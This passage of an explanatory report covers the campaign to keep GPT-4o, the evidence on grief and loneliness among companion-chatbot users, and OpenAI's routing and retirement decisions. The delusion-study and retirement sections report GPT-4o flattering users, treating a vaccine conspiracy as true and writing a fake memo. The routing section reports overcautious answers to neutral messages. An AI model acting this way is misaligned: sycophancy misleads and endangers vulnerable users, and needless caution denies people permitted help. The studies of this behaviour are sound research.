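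### Why protest instead of leaving?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organization's performance gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. Lai draws on later research which found that protest becomes more likely when people would lose a lot by leaving and have few other ways to influence the decision.

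People who leave a familiar service lose their history there and have to learn something new, but a programmer who dislikes GPT-5 can at least try a competitor. The user who wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui" may not be able to switch. If a page of instructions could describe Rui's personality, the user could try to recreate him with another company's model. But if Rui exists only when GPT-4o is generating the answers, only OpenAI can bring him back, and the user's remaining option is to put pressure on the company.

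Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". The idea builds on Banks's research into the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Some Soulmate users thought they could move their companion and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others felt it was tied to the app and grieved for it as if it had died. In the Keep4o posts, Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere. Similarly, Wu found that only 2.3 percent of posts over a longer period were mainly about alternatives.

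People who leave have little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, which weakens this evidence. We would expect few posts about moving even if many thousands of users had quietly switched to another chatbot. The theory explains why the people who stayed were so insistent, but we can't tell from the posts how many left.

Exit also remained partly open, because people with some technical skill could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to make this access affordable for individuals, with a "Legacy Interface" for those who cannot code. In Hirschman's terms, the petition also used voice to ask for exit, because it called on OpenAI to open-source the model, which would let users run it elsewhere and no longer depend on the company to keep it available.

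If this account is right, protest will overrepresent the most attached users. Someone who mildly preferred GPT-4o could switch models and forget about it, while someone who felt there was no other Rui had a strong reason to post daily.

### Complaints outside the campaign

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) gives a better idea of how far the dissatisfaction spread because it didn't start from the hashtag. It covers 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, dating from October 2022 to December 2025. The study used an AI model to classify posts as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the periods before and after each new model's release.

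After GPT-5 came out, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. No other OpenAI release in the study was received as badly, and on average the company's releases slightly improved sentiment. Among all the companies' releases, only DeepSeek's R1 did worse, largely because heavy demand kept making its service fail.

The complaints that grew most after GPT-5's release were about removed features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behavior. There were fewer of these complaints when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 later that year, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe the change as de-escalation more than enthusiasm.

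This doesn't mean that most users disliked GPT-5. Reddit posts about AI models lean negative anyway, with 38 percent negative and 20 percent positive across the whole study. The people who post there are probably more technical than the average user, and those who posted after the launch may not be the same people who posted before it. Reddit users also complained when GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Complaints about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 points that month, the largest increase for any theme in the study, mainly because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and camera features that people couldn't use yet.

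### How many people signed?

The main Change.org petition, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", had over 13,000 signatures on 2 February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) reported 21,900 just after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Change.org's *4o* page later showed 23,689.

Several smaller petitions ran alongside the main one. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* had 1,196 signatures from people who wanted a permanent "Legacy Access" switch. The petition against routing had 513. Adding these to the main petition's total would count some people twice, because anyone who signed one had good reason to sign the others.

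A petition is a better guide than a hashtag to how many people care, because one person's 79 posts don't add 79 signatures. But signing takes little effort, and a signer may never have used GPT-4o much. The total also can't fall as people lose interest. And it leaves out everyone who never heard of the petition or doesn't sign petitions, presumably most of ChatGPT's users.

Live events are even harder to interpret, because a few hundred determined viewers can send thousands of messages. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman appeared on the podcast TBPN a week before the February retirement, a host said that "thousands of messages" about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

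### What does 0.1 percent mean?

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. It didn't say whether it had counted free users in the total, though they had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025.

If OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent is a share of all users, and 5 percent of users pay, then out of every 100,000 users, 100 choose GPT-4o and 5,000 pay. Only paying users can choose GPT-4o, so those 100 are 2 percent of paying users, which is twenty times OpenAI's figure.

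According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in early 2026, so about 5.6 percent of users paid for a consumer subscription. If 0.1 percent of all users chose GPT-4o, that would be 900,000 people, equal to 1.8 percent of consumer subscribers. Including the more than 9 million paying business users would lower that share to about 1.5 percent.

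Even this assumes that OpenAI was using its weekly users as the total. It may have meant daily users, or only those who could choose GPT-4o. The table compares these possibilities, using an invented figure for daily users that is half the weekly one.

| What "users" might mean | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 50 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.8% |
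| 450 million daily users (assumed) | 450,000 | 0.9% |
| 50 million subscribers | 50,000 | 0.1% |

If some subscribers were on plans that didn't include GPT-4o, its share among those who could choose it would be somewhat higher. A daily figure also leaves out people who used it once or twice a week.

Even on the highest estimate in the table, about 98 percent of subscribers did not choose GPT-4o on a given day, so OpenAI was right that the great majority had moved on. Kuyda's early count of Replika users who switched back to the old version was similarly low, but unlike OpenAI, she gave it as a share of those eligible, a "low single-digit percent".

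How representative the campaign looks depends heavily on which total is right. If 900,000 people were choosing GPT-4o each day, the main petition's 23,689 signatures would equal less than 3 percent of them. If only 50,000 were, the signatures would equal almost half. OpenAI could settle this by saying what the 0.1 percent was a percentage of.

The number of people choosing GPT-4o also differs from the number attached to it. Some subscribers presumably chose it for its prose or out of habit. Others who were attached to it may have given up by January because the router kept replacing it, or may have cancelled their subscriptions and so were no longer counted.

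The January figure also doesn't measure how many people wanted GPT-4o in August 2025. GPT-4o was the default until 7 August, so most people who used it had never chosen it over another model. A free user who lost it that week and couldn't afford to subscribe would not be among the 0.1 percent, and nobody counted her as a protester unless she posted or signed something.

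## Were users harmed by the attachment, by losing the chatbot, or by both?

Complaints are an unreliable measure of lasting harm, because users upset by a change may recover and users harmed by a chatbot may never complain. Researchers have fairly good evidence that losing a companion chatbot distressed some users for at least a few weeks. The evidence on continued use is more mixed, and it is harder to interpret because we can't observe how heavy users would have fared without the chatbot.

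### Replika's forums before and after the filter

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The researchers used software to classify each post's mood, then compared posts from before and after 3 February, the date they give for the loss of erotic roleplay.

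| | Before 3 February | After 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25 percent to about 38 percent and stayed high nearly every day until the end of the month. De Freitas and colleagues found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023. So neither a seasonal drop in mood nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

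The proportional increase in mental health posts is alarming, but it rests on small numbers. People mentioned refunds about five times as often as mental health. The software's word list also included phrases such as "I feel alone", which people use in many situations. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle. But in 32 of those 34, the writer blamed changes in their Replika.

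Forum posts can't show how common this distress was among Replika's users, most of whom presumably never posted. Press coverage may have drawn newcomers to the forums, and the moderators' suicide-prevention messages may have encouraged people to discuss their mental health. The data end in February, a month before Luka restored the old version, so we can't tell whether people recovered once they had their partners back.

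### Why did it feel like losing someone?

Replika's users still had the app, and their chatbots kept the same names and faces. De Freitas and colleagues think that many users grieved anyway because of "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research into how people judge whether a friend or relative is still the same person after an illness. Changes in morality or personality affect these judgments more than changes in memories or desires.

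Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes a similar theory for robots that people live with for years. According to Ru, an owner recognizes a particular robot by its body and voice, by how it usually behaves, and by what it is "in relation to me". Nobody has tested the whole theory, but it fits both cases. Butterworth's Lily Rose still had her pink hair in February 2023, and GPT-4o's users still had their old conversations in August 2025, but the chatbots treated their users differently than before.

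De Freitas and colleagues tested their explanation on 320 users of companion apps. Each person imagined that the company had updated their companion. Some imagined that it thought and acted exactly as before, and others imagined that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The researchers told half of each group that they could return to the original version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale.

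| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion is unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The cold update caused much more mourning, which the analysis linked to the feeling that the original companion was gone. The option to return reduced mourning by about a quarter. This gives some support to Luka's and OpenAI's decisions to restore the earlier behavior, but people who could go back after the update still expected to mourn more than twice as much as people who had the same option and an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a change.

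These were predictions about an imaginary update, and people can be poor judges of how they will feel. The participants also learned immediately that they could restore the old version, while Replika's users waited seven weeks without knowing whether they would be able to.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users about updates that made the companion more capable. Average mourning was 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion understood language better. It was 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. So people can mourn after an upgrade, which is relevant to GPT-5. But the language improvement had only a small effect, and GPT-5's launch resembled the third scenario even less than the second.

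### How close were these users to their chatbots?

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users. In one survey, 101 users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various things in their lives if those things ceased to exist. They gave Replika 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favorite brand 47.

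In the second survey, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests that users felt more than annoyance at losing something they had paid for, although the refund posts show that many were annoyed too.

Both groups probably contained unusually devoted users, because the researchers recruited them through Replika forums, and Replika's chief executive helped to post the second survey. Members of the first group felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, and De Freitas and his coauthors suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people. If so, the loss would be worse for them, because they may have had few people to turn to.

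### What happened when a whole app closed?

Soulmate's users lost their companions completely when the app closed in 2023. Banks asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorically or literally. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes one man, Mike, whose companion was called Anne, as saying, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life."

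Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works, reports that a few of the users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. Many discussed the coming shutdown with the companion, and most saved its persona so they could recreate it elsewhere. Banks warns that people who lose a chatbot may grieve deeply without support if those around them don't accept that the loss is real.

Banks's study gives a good account of what the loss was like for people who wanted to talk about it. It had 58 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how many Soulmate users grieved or how many were still grieving a year later.

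Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a more general pattern. They listed 30 occasions when a company changed or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship, including Replika's filter and GPT-4o's removal. For 19 of these, they could analyze about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums, covering 90 days before the event to 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated changes in mood.

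On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feelings rose as soon as the disruption began, and grief-related language became more intense. The effects on several measures were larger when the company removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship, and when it offered no practical help with the transition. Do and colleagues classify both Replika's filter and GPT-4o's removal as cases where the company removed something important to the relationship.

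The way they chose the events may make these effects look more typical than they are. Apart from closures and losses of access, events made the list only if they had caused a documented negative reaction, so an update that changed people's companions without upsetting them would not have qualified. The result therefore describes what happens when a disruption goes badly, but can't be used to estimate how often that is.

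Software also classified the emotional content of these posts, as it did for the Replika forums. Two weeks is too short to show how people fared later. Someone who writes in despair on the third day may be fine by the thirtieth, or may have stopped posting because they are much worse.

Some evidence suggests that companies can make the loss easier for users. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they had been warned that an AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a chatbot relationship isn't inherently harmful and is sometimes essential, but becomes traumatic when a company cuts people off without helping them through it. If so, some of the distress in 2023 and 2025 came from how Luka and OpenAI made the change, and more notice or a gradual transition might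 have prevented it.

### Do companion chatbots make people less lonely?

The evidence doesn't support the simple view that companion chatbots are bad for people and that losing one, like giving up cigarettes, may be painful but good for them in the long run.

De Freitas and colleagues cite several studies in which Replika users reported feeling less lonely and, in one study, having fewer suicidal thoughts. People who like an app may overestimate how much it helps them, so experiments are more convincing. In experiments published in 2024, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. The benefit continued over a week of use.

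A week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also assigned people to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

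At first, people who used voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These results don't suggest that intimate conversation is the main danger, although four weeks with an assigned chatbot is very different from three years with one the user has named and "married".

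Time spent with the chatbot mattered more consistently. In Do and colleagues' summary of the finding, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, socialized less, and were more likely to use it in problematic ways.

### Why can't we conclude that heavy use makes people lonely?

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the subject of conversation, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the small daily minimum. The trial's link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, and at least three explanations fit it.

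- Heavy use makes people lonelier, for example because it takes up evenings they would have spent with friends.
- Lonely people use the chatbot more because they have fewer people to talk to.
- Something else causes both. A divorce can leave a man lonely and also give him long, empty evenings to fill.

An invented example shows how the correlation could mislead. Ana starts at 8 on a ten-point loneliness scale, talks to a chatbot for two hours a day and ends the month at 7. Ben starts at 3, uses it for ten minutes a day and is still at 3 a month later. The heavy user ends up much lonelier than the light user, even though the chatbot may have helped her and did nothing for him.

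Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring how lonely people are at the start, which would show that Ana had improved. But a starting measurement doesn't account for events during the month. If Ana's sister moves abroad in the second week, Ana may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and it will look as though the chatbot made her lonely.

Do and colleagues cite one study that fits the second explanation, in which Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer friends and relatives offline were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that this kind of use was associated with lower well-being. The first explanation could also be true. A lonely person might turn to a chatbot, feel better that evening, and then have less reason to call anyone.

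Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes another attempt to distinguish cause from coincidence. The researchers, several of whom also worked on the study of disruptions, matched companion users on Reddit with similar people and compared how each group's language changed. Companion users' posts came to contain more signs of several kinds of distress. In interviews, though, users said their chatbots also gave them emotional validation and a chance to practice social situations. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for things people don't reveal on Reddit, such as a divorce.

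A better approach is to randomize the chatbot feature that might cause the harm. Kirk and colleagues did this in trials with about 3,500 people, adjusting a model's inner workings to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behavior. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more interested in future AI companionship. A month of regular use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health.

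This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause attachment, and that people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Some addictions follow the same pattern, so slow harm is plausible. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit from a month of use, but they didn't find that it left people worse off.

### Did GPT-4o have more empathy than later models?

Many Keep4o supporters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The messages came from 14 conversations written by a clinical psychologist about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 answers in total. An AI system scored each answer from 1 to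 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing that someone was in danger, but somewhat worse at avoiding advice it should have left to a professional. Keeman and Keeman consider the gap in crisis recognition most serious in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

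Keeman and Keeman's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the protesters misdiagnosed what they had lost. They told every model to "be warm", which could easily have hidden differences in how warm the models are by default. Nearly all the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for one model to score higher than another. They tested a small GPT-5 model, while the subscribers who complained in August 2025 had mostly used larger ones. The scoring system is the first author's commercial product, and nobody has yet checked it against human experts.

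Empathy scores also don't measure what Butterworth wanted from Lily Rose, or what the Keep4o user wanted from Rui. A stranger can respond to your bad news with perfect sympathy without being your friend. If De Freitas and colleagues are right about identity discontinuity, people would have grieved even if GPT-5 had matched GPT-4o on every measure of empathy.

Keeman and Keeman's explanation is that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally produced striking insights that people remembered. Their data give this limited support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied more than either, and there was no campaign to save o4-mini. They argue that few people had personal conversations with o4-mini, which is reasonable but leaves the explanation untested.

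### Did GPT-4o encourage delusions more than GPT-5?

News reports and lawsuits describe people whose long conversations with chatbots preceded psychotic episodes or suicide. Individual cases can't show how often this happens, or what would have happened without the chatbot. But researchers can test how a chatbot responds when a user starts to lose touch with reality.

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another AI model played the user and started from one of 14 messages about topics such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and homemade scientific theories. In half the conversations, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand, because most people use these models there, and the rest went through the API. Two human graders marked harmful behaviors, including flattery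 and treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behavior. In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and wrote a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. It then offered to write a fake official denial to go with the memo.

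GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation continued. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose beliefs are getting stranger as they talk. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn, and did so more often than it disagreed.

Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations with each model in ChatGPT, and their graders agreed only moderately. The conversations were also temporary chats, in which ChatGPT doesn't draw on earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory can reinforce delusions, so real users with a long chat history could get worse answers than these tests suggest.

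Their comparison with the API also affects how to read Keeman and Keeman's results. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT's router may explain some of this difference, if it was passing sensitive messages to other models during the tests. Keeman and Keeman used only the API, so the GPT-4o that missed signs of self-harm in their tests may have been worse than the one subscribers used. GPT-5 was also unstable through the API, showing about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior in August 2025 and roughly the reverse by October.

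Both studies suggest that GPT-4o handled some dangerous conversations worse than the models that replaced it, which is consistent with OpenAI's own sycophancy tests. They don't show how many people were harmed, because no real people took part as users and most of GPT-4o's conversations were presumably nothing like the ones tested.

### How many people were at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of emotional reliance.

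According to Kirgis and colleagues, Altman reported 800 million weekly users that month. On that basis, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning each week. The same person may be counted in several weeks and several categories, so we can't add the figures across weeks or categories.

Small errors can change these estimates a lot, as OpenAI warned. Suppose its system flags 1,500 of every million people (0.15 percent), but wrongly flags one in every thousand people who show no signs of suicidal planning. About 1,000 of the 1,500 would then be false alarms. The system could also miss many real cases, because people can plan suicide without telling a chatbot. OpenAI chose the definitions and ran the detection, and outsiders don't have the conversations they would need to check either.

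Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused its users' distress. Some of them would be suicidal or psychotic even if it had never existed, and some may have turned to it because they were already in trouble. If suicidal thinking were more common among people who don't use ChatGPT than among those who do, 1.2 million would still be a large number of people in need of help, but it would not suggest that the chatbot had put them in danger.

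OpenAI also did not break the estimates down by model, so we can't tell whether people who had gone back to GPT-4o were more likely to show these signs than people using GPT-5. Even if they were, that alone would not show that GPT-4o was the cause, since people who were already struggling may have been the keenest to get it back.

### Is it worse to lose the chatbot or to keep it?

The harm from losing the chatbot comes within days and falls on people who are already attached, probably hardest on those with few other relationships. It is easy to see because they know what happened and can blame the company. Any harm from continued use would build slowly. It would fall mainly on heavy users, including some who aren't yet attached, and on friends and relatives who see less of them. Many of these people would not recognize it as harm.

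The same person can be harmed by both the attachment and the loss. Someone who lets friendships lapse over two years with a chatbot has more to lose when the company removes it, and fewer people to turn to for help. Grief after a removal could therefore mean that the chatbot was giving someone valuable support, or that it had replaced support they used to get from other people, and a sad post on Reddit looks much the same in either case.

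None of these studies followed attached users who lost their chatbot alongside similar users who kept it. That comparison would have to continue for months, because losing a chatbot could make people feel worse in the first week and better by the sixth month.

Neither event allows a fair comparison between users who lost the chatbot and users who got it back. In August 2025, only subscribers got GPT-4o back, and people who pay for a chatbot differ from people who don't in income and probably in attachment. Luka's cutoff date for restoring the old Replika allows a slightly better comparison, because people who joined in the last days of January 2023 were probably similar to those who joined in the first days of February. But neither group had used Replika long enough to have much of a relationship to lose.

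The next time a company retires a model that people are attached to, it could randomly choose some willing users to keep the model six months longer than the rest, and ask everyone throughout about their mood, friendships and use of other chatbots. If the people who lost it earlier recovered within a few weeks and were seeing more of their friends by the end, that would be good evidence that keeping the chatbot had been slowly harming users. If they were still lonelier than the others after six months, that would suggest the chatbot had been helping them.

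## Why was GPT-4o's second retirement, in February 2026, not reversed?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. Users posted even more than they had in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. By then it knew how few people chose GPT-4o each day and had worked some of the model's style into newer ones, and it gave both as its reasons. It was also fighting lawsuits in which families blamed GPT-4o for deaths, though its notice didn't mention the lawsuits.

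### The router and emotional conversations

From September 2025, subscribers who had regained access to GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when they wrote about their feelings.

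Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The Decoder pointed out that this covers far more than acute distress. For example, a woman describing an argument with her sister is discussing something emotional, but she isn't in crisis. The Decoder also described a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that the router often sent harmless personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness, to a stricter model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". One user's tests aren't enough to determine how often this happened across ChatGPT, but Turley's wording suggests that OpenAI intended the router to apply broadly.

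ChatGPT did not say which model was answering unless the user asked. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn off the switching between models, and that one complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Many users were paying partly for the right to choose a model. Some neurodivergent users had relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts. The Decoder reported that they were now getting overly cautious answers to neutral statements and that ChatGPT lost track of the conversation more often. One user complained to OpenAI that the routing amounted to denying service to paying customers.

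The router was a sensible compromise if OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-4o available for most purposes while reducing the risk. Tests suggest that GPT-4o handled some dangerous conversations worse than newer models, and the router replaced it in that kind of conversation. But attached users had wanted it back for these same conversations. The novelist with two months of savings could still get GPT-4o's help with chapter three, but GPT-5 might answer if she wrote that nobody believed in her.

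On 3 October, OpenAI changed where the router sent these messages. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to respond better to distress, and said this model now did as well as the slower reasoning model. OpenAI reported that the score on a mental health test rose from 0.273 for the August version to 0.926 for the October one. The test was new, and OpenAI wrote it, but the August score was so low that GPT-5 probably wasn't very safe in its first few weeks either.

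### Warmth becomes a setting

On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards* quotes that part of the post. He also promised a version of ChatGPT that could have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that he said verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December.

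Thirteen days later, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. OpenAI says the section supports people's connections to the wider world, even when they see the chatbot as a kind of companion. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, and gives examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

OpenAI put this section at the "root" level, the highest level of authority in the Model Spec. Developers and users can change much of a model's behavior, but nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. So a user could ask for a chatty, affectionate ChatGPT that used a lot of emoji, but couldn't ask it to help her withdraw from her friends.

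Altman's promise and the new section are compatible if warmth and reliance are separate, which is roughly the position OpenAI took. OpenAI let users adjust the model's warmth but tried to reduce reliance for everyone. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI trained the new default model to detect when someone was treating it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people, and said it would expect the same of future models. However, the Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, and a model can still fall short of it.

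OpenAI was also under pressure to grow. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November that Turley had declared a "Code Orange" in October because of competition, with a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Employees told them he had said that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. This pressure makes it more surprising that OpenAI still chose to retire a model that some users loved.

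OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Users could choose a base style, such as Friendly, and separately adjust warmth and enthusiasm. The adult version did not arrive in December. At the end of January, OpenAI said it was "continuing to make progress" on it, and had begun in most markets to predict which users were under 18. No adult version appears in its model release notes up to late May 2026, although OpenAI might have announced one elsewhere.

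### The notice of 29 January

OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It would also remove GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking on the same day, so users would lose both GPT-4o and the model that had replaced it in August.

In the notice, OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now reflected this feedback, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also promised fewer refusals and fewer "preachy" answers, a concession to some of the same people.

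Users reacted bitterly. Futurism (2026) described an invitation-only Reddit forum, r/4oforever, with thousands of members. One user complained that GPT-5.2 wasn't even "allowed to say 'I love you'". Another wrote, "No 4o — no subscription for me."

The campaign failed even though the Keep4o posts that Wu collected drew about 58 million views. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One of them wrote afterwards that they had made their demands and left nothing behind, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

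A louder protest might even have made some opponents of GPT-4o more certain of their views. In November, the OpenAI employee who had called the model insufficiently aligned argued that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. He argued that GPT-4o had become so good at satisfying people's preferences that they fought to stop its retirement. There is no evidence that the people who made the decision agreed with him. His argument is also too convenient, because it would count any campaign to save a product as a reason to withdraw it.

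### What was left of GPT-4o

Business customers kept GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it through the API. But the API offers several versions of GPT-4o, and the one that mattered most to attached users was the first to be retired.

OpenAI updated that version, chatgpt-4o-latest, along with the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The other versions are dated and don't change. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to put its latest improvements into a dated version, but according to Wu it never did. The newest dated version is from November 2024, so a person who became attached to GPT-4o as it was in the summer of 2025 can't get that model back through the API.

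OpenAI is also shutting down the dated versions of GPT-4o. It scheduled the oldest, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. A later copy of the page lists 14 January 2027 for the other two, from August and November 2024. OpenAI notified developers of this on 14 October, three months ahead. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and someone objected on its community forum to a shutdown "without required notice". However, the January date also applies to GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, so the short notice doesn't look like a special measure against GPT-4o.

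As access shrank, campaigners began asking for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help. In a petition dated 2 February 2026, campaigners asked OpenAI to release them for non-commercial research. By October it had only 472 signatures, while the main petition had 23,930, barely more than in the spring.

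In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a license that would let anyone use and modify them. According to 量子位, the coalition argued that OpenAI's safety report from August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. If OpenAI wasn't ready to release the weights, the coalition wanted it to at least promise not to delete them. On 7 October, a longtime campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed a policy for archiving retired models. He asked for the trained model but not the data or methods behind it, and compared this to wanting a dish without the recipe.

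The safety ratings the coalition cites don't cover sycophancy or emotional reliance, which are the main worry. The version it wants is probably close to GG, which OpenAI restored after the failed April 2025 update. Altman included GG among the updates he called too sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and could later route distressed users away from GPT-4o, but it could do neither if thousands of people had copied the model's weights.

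OpenAI has not responded to any of these proposals, according to 量子位. Its rival Anthropic has promised to preserve, for as long as it exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released. It also kept its Claude Opus 3 model available to paying users after officially retiring it in January 2026. A company can therefore retire a model and still let people use it, at least if few enough people do.

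### Did more notice make the difference?

The Hans India's *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (2026) treats the two weeks' notice as Altman keeping his promise of advance warning. He had promised "plenty of notice", and it is debatable whether 15 days qualifies. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, a reasoning model. GPT-4o's users had complained the most about a sudden removal, but they got the shortest notice of the three.

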